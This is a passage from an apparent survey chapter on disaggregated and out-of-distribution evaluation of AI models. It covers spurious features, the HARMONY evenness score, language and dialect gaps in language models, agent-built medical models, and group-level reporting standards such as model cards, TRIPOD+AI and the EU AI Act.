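**Reliance on spurious features** is the last thing to check. The developer can change only the suspected cue, for example by putting the same bird on a different background, and see whether the predictions change. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) proves for a simplified two-class setting that the accuracy gap between groups grows with the strength of the spurious correlation. But *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that removing the cue can lower accuracy, and by more for some groups than others.

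The developer also has to decide what makes a cue unacceptable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers object to cues that are irrelevant to the task, stop working on new data, differ from what a person would use, or cause social harm. One of their examples is a pneumonia model that used a metal token in the corner of X-rays, which technicians placed differently at different hospitals. A test at a new hospital would show whether the cue stops working, but not whether a doctor would accept it.

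More than one check may find a problem. Doing the checks in order mainly prevents wasted work, such as collecting thousands of new examples when the existing labels are wrong.

### When nobody can close the gap

Zhang and colleagues argue that not all gaps between groups need correcting, because some groups have harder cases and forcing equal scores can hurt everyone. That is a good argument against making a model worse for younger patients, but it doesn't show that the model is good enough for older ones.

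In the Bronx, about 12 of every 13 people the stop-and-frisk model flagged had no weapon. Koh and colleagues point out that stops with such low precision may violate the US Fourth Amendment, which requires reasonable suspicion. Showing that no better model was possible with the same data would strengthen the case against using a model for these stops. The team opposes stop-and-frisk with or without machine learning.

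A hospital could let its readmission model answer only the clear cases, where it is right 95% of the time in both groups, and leave the rest to doctors. But the model would then answer for 80% of younger patients and only 20% of older ones, so most of the benefit would go to the younger group. Collecting better information about older patients could help them more, if such information exists. Until then, the hospital should compare the model's accuracy for older patients with that of their doctors. A model that is right 67% of the time may be unfit for use if doctors are right 75% of the time, but withholding it could do harm if they are right only 60% of the time.

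## Applying the method to language models

Anyone can check that Camelyon17's training set contains no slides from the test hospital. Outsiders can't run a check like this on most large language models, because developers train them on enormous collections of text and disclose little about the contents. Even basic facts can be missing, such as when the training data ends. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) had to rely on a third-party website for this date for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

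The training weights in the mixture formula are unknown for language models, so nobody can show that a domain's weight is zero. A model may score high because it generalizes well or because it has seen the test questions. Researchers therefore mostly compare groups within a test, such as topics, languages, dialects or users, without claiming that any of them is new to the model. This resembles how CivilComments is scored, except that nobody knows how common each group was in training.

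The ECLeKTic dataset comes closer to an unseen domain. It tests facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, using questions in eleven others. Most of a model's training text about each fact is probably in the original language, although other websites may cover it in the other languages.

### HARMONY: measuring how even a score is

Many language model benchmarks have no group labels, or only broad ones such as "college physics". *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) forms groups from the model's behaviour and computes a score, HARMONY, for how evenly the model performs across them.

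For each question $x_i$, they take the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the positions in the correct answer. Call this distribution $\bar p_i$. The similarity of two questions is

$$S(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_i \,\Vert\, \bar p_j) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_j \,\Vert\, \bar p_i)\big]\Big),$$

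where the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ, and $\tau$ sets the scale. A clustering algorithm then sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

Let $w_i$ be group $i$'s share of the questions, $a_i$ the model's accuracy on it and $\mu$ the overall accuracy. Each group gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average, and HARMONY is the normalized entropy of these weights over the $k$ groups:

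$$p_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i.$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets how far from the average counts as far. It is 1.4826 times the median distance between each group's accuracy and the median group accuracy, with a minimum of 0.02.

Suppose a benchmark has four groups of equal size, and a model answers 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of their questions correctly, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The median group accuracy is 75%. The groups' distances from that median are 15, 5, 5 and 35 points, and the median distance is 10 points, so $b = 0.148$.

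| Accuracy | Distance from average | Exponential factor | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 10 points | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0 points | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 30 points | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The entropy is 0.95, and dividing by $\log 4 = 1.39$ gives a HARMONY of 0.69. If the model scored 70% in every group, HARMONY would be 1.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the method to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open-weight models from five families. On benchmarks with a low average HARMONY, the score also tended to vary more between models, with a correlation of −0.79 between the mean and the variance.

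They then removed questions that were very similar to others, to stop large clusters from dominating the average. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. It changed substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, and the change was statistically significant for many models. The procedure removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which could by itself produce larger changes, but the pattern held when the team removed the same share from every benchmark. PubMedQA's average therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions, though the new mix may not be any closer to what doctors or researchers would ask.

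HARMONY can also change when accuracy hardly does. As two OLMo 2 models were trained on more text, their HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, while their accuracy improved only slightly. Larger models performed more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families and less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families.

### What HARMONY misses

A model can be evenly bad. If it scored 30% in all four groups, its HARMONY would still be 1.

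The bandwidth causes a less obvious problem because it grows with the spread it is used to measure. Halving each group's distance from the average in the example gives accuracies of 80%, 75%, 70% and 55%. The bandwidth halves too, so HARMONY stays at 0.69 even though the gap between the best and worst groups shrinks from 50 points to 25.

HARMONY can also be high when a model fails completely on one group. With ten equal groups, nine at 80% accuracy and one at zero, the score is $\log 9/\log 10 = 0.95$. Conversely, a model with identical accuracy in four groups scores only 0.42 if one group supplies 85% of the questions and the others supply 5% each. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the score to reflect group sizes as well as performance, but this makes a low value hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies.

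Because the groups come from the model's behaviour, two models' scores on one benchmark may describe different groups. Between models of the same family, the similarities between questions had an average correlation of 0.73 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 0.33 on BoolQ. Fixed groups based on question text avoid this problem and work for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. HARMONY scores from the two kinds of groups had a correlation of 0.90, with an average difference of 0.11. The broad ranking of benchmarks is therefore fairly robust, but small differences between models can depend on which kind of group is used.

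The groups can also be very small. On electromagnetism in a college physics test, Qwen3-4B scored 83.3% and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 66.7%, but the group has only six questions, so they differ by one answer. A stronger example is a group of 17 questions on physical phenomena, where Qwen3-8B got three right (17.6%), compared with 57.8% on the whole test. HARMONY is most useful for finding benchmarks whose group results deserve a closer look. It can't replace those results, and the paper doesn't suggest that it should.

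### The same questions in different languages

Comparisons between hospitals can be misleading because one test set may be harder than the other. Asking the same question in two languages avoids this problem, but a translation error can make a question unanswerable.

Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models on ECLeKTic, on school maths problems in ten languages besides English (MGSMv2), and on academic multiple-choice questions in 28 (MMLU-ProX-Lite). They asked each question ten times per language. If $s_i$ is the share of correct answers to question $i$ in the original language and $t_i$ is the average share in the others, their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin:

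$$\text{HAT} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

A HAT score of 1 means that, on the whole, the model does as well in the other languages as in the original. The simple gap in accuracy can be misleading. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, it was 2.7 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 6.4 for the largest, because the smallest model answered few questions correctly in any language. HAT rose from 0.58 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest.

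The language gap has nearly closed on two of the benchmarks. The median HAT score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on the maths problems, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on the academic questions. The "newer" group leaves out some recent models because an algorithm picked those that best fitted a separate trend. On the academic questions, for example, it grouped Claude Opus 4.7 with the older models. Progress also held up when the researchers split the models strictly by date, but they warn that some of it could come from test questions leaking into the training data.

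Models made no such progress on ECLeKTic. They transferred facts better between languages with the same script (0.79) than between languages with different scripts (0.62), but script made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. Reasoning seems to carry over between languages more easily than recall of particular facts.

A performance gap between languages that has closed on easy questions can reappear on harder ones. *XLGoBench* (2026) tests models on algorithmic tasks of adjustable complexity. Models scored near 100% in every language on simple versions, but gaps appeared at intermediate complexity and were largest in Tamil and Telugu.

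Long tasks also leave more room for errors. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, translated tasks for AI agents into ten languages. The agents work with simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar, and the table shows how often they solved a task in at least one of three attempts:

| Agent's model | English | Other languages | Gap | Other languages ÷ English |
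|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 points | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 86% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 86% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 81% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 67% |

Allowing three attempts understates the problem. Claude's gap was 14.0 points on single attempts and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed, so people using other languages got a less reliable agent.

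The team traced Claude's failures with an automated procedure, and human reviewers agreed with it in 91% of the cases they checked. The procedure attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the grading. In one mistranslated task, about calendar events with certain titles, the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used a word for job titles, and Claude failed every time. If the model's 55% share applies to the 14-point gap on single attempts, the model accounts for about 8 points. The shares depend heavily on which failures are examined. Among tasks that Claude always solved in English and never in the other language, translation caused about 55% of the failures and the model 33%.

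Caciolai and colleagues also conclude that the gap doesn't close with scale, since it was 8.1 points for the weakest of four Qwen 3.5 models and 12.7 points for the strongest, which was also the largest. But scores rose in both English and the other languages, and the averages imply that the success rate in other languages went from about 55% of the English rate to 60%. The gap in points therefore exaggerates the decline, as Bajpai and colleagues would predict.

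Models don't always do best in English. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), average accuracy was 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher in Chinese than in English, while GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 8.3 points lower.

The largest gaps are in languages with little text online. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate a text through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 for widely used languages and 75.4 for African and South American ones. The next best model scored 43.7 on the African and South American languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, found rapid recent progress on languages with little text online, although most of the 53 models it tested were near chance at detecting grammatical errors.

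### Dialects and users

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammar rules to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". They report accuracy drops of up to 20%, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English.

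Retesting a model only on questions it first answered correctly makes a drop almost inevitable. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the small model Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English. Yet it missed the Singaporean versions of 21.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English. Since its overall score was the same, it must have gained about as many correct answers on other questions, so the 21.6% mostly measures inconsistency, including lucky guesses that didn't repeat.

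Across all the rewritten questions, the differences were smaller. GPT-4o mini lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points in African American English on the three benchmarks, and between 1.6 and 3.1 points in Singaporean English. Its largest drop, 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, is probably misleading because the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 questions that the rules changed, while the standard English score covers 11,672. On questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English caused the smallest drop of the six dialects.

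A few grammar rules accounted for much of the drop in performance. Using "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and saying "it's" for "there is" each accounted for at least 45% of the drop on the questions they affected. These were small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Automatic rewriting may also understate the problem, since Pan and colleagues cite work that found larger drops with text written by people.

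*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) instead used 100 excerpts from recordings of real conversations. It tested whether GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify five grammatical features and write a suitable next turn. Models that could detect the dialect did not reliably use it well. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which models did consistently worse on messages in Indian languages typed in the Latin alphabet, even when the models appeared to understand what the user wanted.

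Dialect also gives a model a clue about who is writing. A lower score could mean that the model misread the grammar or that it responded differently to the apparent user, since rewriting the question changes both the grammar and the apparent user. To separate these effects, researchers can keep the question in standard English and change only a detail about the user, such as a name or stated age. For factual questions, any consistent difference in accuracy would then come from that detail. For advice, a different answer may be appropriate, so evaluators also have to decide which details should affect the answer.

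Opinion questions have no correct answer to score, so researchers compare a model's answers with those that different groups give in surveys. Badhe and colleagues report that models, especially those trained further on human feedback, lean toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The studies they cite are mostly older, so current models may differ.

### Medical models built by AI agents

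Researchers can still hold out a domain when a language model builds another model from data the researchers supply. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents labelled patient records and 12 hours to develop models for 15 medical prediction tasks. The agents had no internet access and never saw the test outcomes. Five of the tasks tested the models on a different patient group, hospital or period.

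The table shows scores on a scale where 0 is an uninformative prediction and 1 is a perfect one. The percentages compare each score with the score on the corresponding task without the shift. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The simple models used fixed settings.

| Test with a shift | Simple model | Codex | Share kept, range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, different patient group | 0.372 (100%) | 0.385 (99%) | 85–99% |
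| Breast cancer, later period | 0.724 (99%) | 0.745 (103%) | 97–103% (three of the four agents) |
| Death in intensive care, new hospitals | 0.736 (99%) | 0.751 (100%) | 99–100% |
| Sepsis, new hospital | 0.199 (52%) | 0.231 (52%) | 41–63% |
| Sepsis, new hospital, with 500 of its patients in training | 0.248 (65%) | 0.299 (67%) | 34–67% |

The results for later breast cancer patients and for deaths in intensive care are especially reassuring, because the shifted and unshifted tasks use the same test patients. The sepsis comparison is weaker because its unshifted test covers two hospitals and its shifted test covers only the second, so part of the drop may come from that hospital's patients being harder to predict. Adding 500 patients from the second hospital to the training data helped Codex and the simple model, which suggests that the shift caused some of the drop. But it didn't help every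 agent, and each agent had only three runs per task.

On sepsis, the simple model's performance fell about as much as Codex's at the new hospital, so the agent's more elaborate modelling did not reduce the drop. On all four tasks that involved predicting deaths in intensive care, every valid agent-built model did worst on the oldest third of patients. The average AUROC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.065 to 0.084, similar to the simple models' 0.065 to 0.078.

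The agents rarely looked for such gaps, checking performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid runs. Zhou and colleagues had told them to maximize an overall score. On one task, the researchers also told the agents to make predicted risks match observed frequencies, and the average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 with no loss in AUROC. Adding worst-group performance to the instructions might help in the same way, but the researchers didn't test that.

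## Reporting the results

If an evaluator tests every group but publishes only the average, readers can't work out the group results. The example below shows a fuller report for an invented model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays.

### A specimen report

The developer trained the model on X-rays from hospitals A, B and C, chose its settings using data from hospital D, and tested it on 4,000 adults at hospital E, with one X-ray per patient. Two radiologists who had not seen the model's output decided which patients had pneumonia.

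| Group | Share of patients | With pneumonia | Found (95% interval) | Without pneumonia | False alarms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–59 | 28% | 220 | 93% (89–96) | 900 | 6% (5–8) |
| Men 18–59 | 28% | 260 | 93% (89–96) | 850 | 6% (5–8) |
| Women 60–79 | 17% | 190 | 90% (85–94) | 500 | 8% (6–11) |
| Men 60–79 | 18% | 210 | 91% (86–94) | 520 | 8% (6–11) |
| Women 80 and over | 5% | 70 | 70% (58–79) | 130 | 14% (9–21) |
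| Men 80 and over | 4% | 50 | 84% (71–92) | 100 | 13% (8–21) |
| All patients | 100% | 1,000 | 90% (88–92) | 3,000 | 7% (6–8) |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group definitions | Age on the day of the X-ray and sex in the hospital's records. The developer chose the groups before testing. |
| Worst group | Women 80 and over, 70% found. The interval is 54–82% after widening it to allow for six groups. |
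| ID comparison | New patients at hospitals A, B and C: 94% found overall (1,880 of 2,000) and 80% among women 80 and over (112 of 140). |
| Selection rule | The developer tried 12 settings and kept the one with the best worst-group result at hospital D. The threshold for a positive result also comes from D. Hospital E played no part in these choices. |
| Training runs | Across five runs, the model found 88–91% of all cases and 64–73% of those in women 80 and over. The table shows the version on sale. |
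| Other data | Pretraining used a public collection of X-rays from other hospitals. |
| Not tested | Children (none in the data), ethnicity (on record for only 31% of patients) and bedside X-rays (nine pneumonia cases, which count in the totals). |

From the same data, the developer could truthfully announce that the model "detects pneumonia with 92% accuracy at a new hospital", because it classifies 3,682 of the 4,000 patients correctly. The announcement would leave out that labelling every patient healthy would be 75% accurate, and that the model misses 21 of the 70 women aged 80 and over who have pneumonia.

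### The misreadings each item prevents

Readers can use a group's share of the test set to tell how much it affects the average, and its number of cases to tell how precise its score is. The test included 200 women aged 80 and over, but only the 70 who had pneumonia count toward the proportion of cases the model detected. A reader who knew only the figure of 200 would expect a confidence interval about 40% narrower than the actual one.

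The intervals keep readers from ranking groups that the data can't separate. Among patients aged 80 and over, the share of cases the model found was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 29 points. The test shows that the model does worse on the oldest women than on younger patients, but not that it does worse on them than on men of the same age.

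The groups also have to combine age and sex. The results look almost even when split by sex alone, with the model finding 89% of women's cases and 91% of men's.

Without the false alarm rates, a developer could make the worst group look better just by lowering the threshold for a positive result. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give another reason to report errors, citing a warning from the US standards agency NIST that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. They also recommend considering relative differences. In the specimen, the model misses 7% of cases in younger women and 30% in the oldest, so the miss rate is 23 points higher in the oldest group and more than four times as high.

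Without the ID comparison, readers might blame the new hospital for the whole problem. The model found only 80% of the oldest women's cases at the hospitals it trained on, so it was already doing badly on this group before the shift. In the WILDS guidelines, Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both ID and OOD results for a related reason. They welcome training methods that raise both scores, but they want readers to be able to distinguish these from methods that reduce the effect of the shift.

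The selection rule shows whether the test was fair. If the developer had tried all 12 settings at hospital E and reported the best, some of the 90% would be due to luck. Koh and colleagues "strongly encourage" developers to make all such choices on the OOD validation data and to use the OOD test data only for the final evaluation. They are most worried about datasets like Camelyon17, where one hospital supplies the entire test set and a method can easily overfit to it.

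Extra training data can make a method look better than it is. The main WILDS leaderboard is therefore limited to training algorithms that use the standard data and default model designs. Entries with other pretraining data or new model designs go on a separate leaderboard. Koh and colleagues also encourage developers to test on every WILDS dataset to which their method applies, though they would still count a large gain on one type of shift as an advance.

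If a report doesn't mention a group, readers may assume the model works for it. Cases can also disappear before scoring. Barocas and colleagues point out that a system can't identify a face until other software has detected it, so a test that uses only detected faces misses every detection failure. If the pneumonia software had rejected some X-rays as unreadable, the developer should have listed those patients by group too.

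### Model cards and later proposals

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page document describing its intended use, test data and performance. The card gives results for single groups and combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible and the decision threshold used. It also lists the factors likely to affect performance separately from the factors the developer tested, and explains any difference between the two lists.

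"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a smile detector that shows why it is useful to report several error rates. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men as a whole than in women. The card includes a caveat that the test data had no labels for race or skin type.

A second card compares two versions of a toxicity classifier. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed more evenly. Because a single update can make group results out of date, each new version needs a new card. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they recommend outside audits as well.

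Barocas and colleagues want evaluators to document their choices in designing the test, including who ran it, whether it took place in a laboratory or in real use, and which other factors could explain a gap between groups. NIST, for example, found that face recognition systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. It noted, however, that the time between the photos also differed between the groups, which might explain the result.

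Holding such a factor constant can hide a failure. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test with only well-lit photos would miss the problem. Barocas and colleagues therefore prefer to test a range of conditions when they want firm evidence. They regard most well-known group evaluations as exploratory. These evaluations are good for finding possible problems but are not designed carefully enough to establish whether a gap is real and what it reflects.

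Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, make four recommendations:

1. Break results down by the features that are likely to affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Design benchmarks that vary these features systematically, and label each example with them.
3. Publish every system's result on every example.
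4. Publish the correct answer and the labelled features of each example.

### Results for each example

Even a good table only gives scores for groups chosen in advance. If the pneumonia developer published a row for each patient, with the correct diagnosis, the model's output and some basic details, other researchers could score the model on groups the developer never considered, check suspicious diagnoses, or compare two models on the same patients. Two models that each find 900 of 1,000 cases may miss the same 100 patients or entirely different ones, and the totals don't show which.

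Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that looked only at the overall scores might replace its radiologists, whereas the individual results suggest keeping them involved.

Few researchers publish this information. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers from leading AI venues fully reported their results. Preparing the data takes work that earns little credit, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws or publish a follow-up first. Published questions can also end up in the training data of language models, which is a further reason not to release them.

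The 4% figure is old, and there are now large public collections of results for individual examples. The developers of HELM, a benchmark for language models, released theirs. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces *OpenEval*, an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items. These projects show that sharing is practical for public benchmarks. Patient records are harder to share, and Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy will sometimes prevent it.

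### How often group results appear

The best evidence on reporting practice comes from medicine. Walston, Takita and colleagues (*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race and ethnicity. Only 77 (14% of the 545) also gave the product's performance for those groups, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity.

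Walston and colleagues found no clear sign that newer studies were more likely to include group performance. They also calculated how low a group's performance could be when only the average is reported. One chest X-ray product found 84% of cases on average, and 47% of the patients were women. By the same reasoning as in the formula for a group's lowest possible accuracy, the product could, in the worst case, have found only 66% of women's cases. The exact limit depends on women's share of the patients with disease, which may not be 47%.

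Even with better reporting, many studies would be too small to compare subgroups reliably. Walston and colleagues estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may have too few patients to compare men and women reliably. One had 1,232 patients in total, but a reliable comparison would have needed about 1,400 of each sex.

Public summaries of US devices contain even less. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 1995 and July 2023. The summaries of 60 devices (8.7%) reported performance by group, and 17 of those covered race or ethnicity. The share reporting performance by group rose from 2.5% of devices before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 on. Manufacturers may have run further tests that the summaries leave out, so these figures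 cover only what doctors and patients can read.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan and found none whose documents gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results by scanner brand. One of these three products detected 65% of lung nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

There doesn't seem to be a similar count for the reports that companies publish with large language models. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell discusses an early example, the announcement that a model behind ChatGPT had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. The announcement didn't show which questions the model got wrong, so a law firm couldn't tell whether the errors were in its area of practice.

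### What laws and medical guidelines require

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to document both overall accuracy and accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also include performance on those groups "when appropriate". The Act sets no numerical minimum for any group.

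These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarizes. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The 2027 date covers high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Providers of systems that don't count as high-risk don't have these duties.

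In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance that recommends reporting an AI device's performance by subgroups such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, but FDA guidance is not legally binding. Of the 691 devices in Lin and colleagues' study, 668 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device, so FDA clearance is not evidence that a product works equally well for all groups.

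Medical researchers also have reporting guidelines for journal articles. The most relevant one for prediction models is the 27-item checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Researchers who follow it report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", and describe how the test data differ from the training data. If they examined differences between hospitals, they report those too. They also have to say when they can't address an item, so readers can see if a subgroup analysis is missing.

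The checklist's separate list for abstracts requires performance estimates with intervals but doesn't mention subgroups. A study can therefore follow both lists and still report only average performance in its abstract, the part most people read.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of the pneumonia model. More than 240 experts and other participants helped develop it. Its wording on groups is weaker, because item 23 of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* calls for details of bias and fairness assessments "if undertaken", so researchers who never compared groups have nothing to report under it. Item 21 is more useful because it requires researchers to separate planned comparisons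 from those they thought of after seeing the data.

### Small groups and missing labels

Publishing results for a very small group can reveal private information. If a village clinic reports that its model found the only pneumonia case in a woman over 80, her neighbours may learn her diagnosis. Leaving out one row doesn't hide its result when the totals are public. If the specimen omitted men aged 80 and over, anyone could subtract the other groups from the totals and recover the result, 42 cases found out of 50.

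The developer could merge the two oldest groups, but the report would then show 76% for everyone aged 80 and over and omit the 70% for women. Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a family of methods that add controlled random noise so that published figures reveal little about any one person. The noise matters most in small groups, where the figures are already imprecise. The developer could also give only approved researchers access to the detailed data. Buolamwini and Gebru restricted their face dataset to non-commercial research, but companies that wanted to test their own products then had to build a similar dataset.

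Often the problem is that nobody recorded the groups at all. Evaluators can guess a person's group from a name or photo, but some guesses will be wrong, and errors tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 70% of another group of the same size, and 20% of each group has the other group's label. If the mislabelled people are otherwise typical, the measured accuracies are

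$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 86\%, \qquad 0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 74\%.$$

The measured gap is 12 points, although the true gap is 20.

Barocas and colleagues also object to guessing people's groups on ethical grounds, since it imposes an identity on people who may reject it. Where possible, evaluators should ask people directly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend marking any labels based on appearance as perceived. Some people may not want a dataset to record their group, however useful the test is, because others could misuse the information.

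Privacy law can also restrict the use of sensitive data. The EU's 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help developers use sensitive data they can obtain, but it doesn't help if a hospital never collected the data. A report can at least include a row for patients whose group is unknown. If the model does unusually badly on them, the results for the known groups are probably not representative.

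### One number to rank by

A hospital comparing 20 products has to choose one, and it can't easily weigh 20 tables against each other, so it needs some way to combine the results. A single score also makes it harder for developers to advertise whichever group result looks best. Burnell and colleagues agree that overall scores are useful for quick comparisons, and they acknowledge that detailed breakdowns take work and produce false findings when the groups are small.

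They object that an overall score depends on a decision about what matters, which usually goes unexplained. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, weights a task about sports and one about cause and effect equally in its overall score. Such weights may be justified, but the score alone doesn't reveal them.

WILDS offers a reasonable compromise: each dataset has one official score for ranking models, and the WILDS software also computes the other scores in Koh and colleagues' paper. A hospital could do the same by setting its rule for choosing a model before it sees the results. For example, it might consider only models that find at least 80% of cases in every group, then pick the one that finds the most cases overall.

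The specimen model would fail this rule because it found only 70% of cases among the oldest women. A rival that found 88% of cases overall and 82% in its worst group would rank above it, despite the lower average. The hospital should still check the intervals, since a small group can score just above 80% by chance. Another hospital that prefers a different cutoff can re-rank the models from the published tables.
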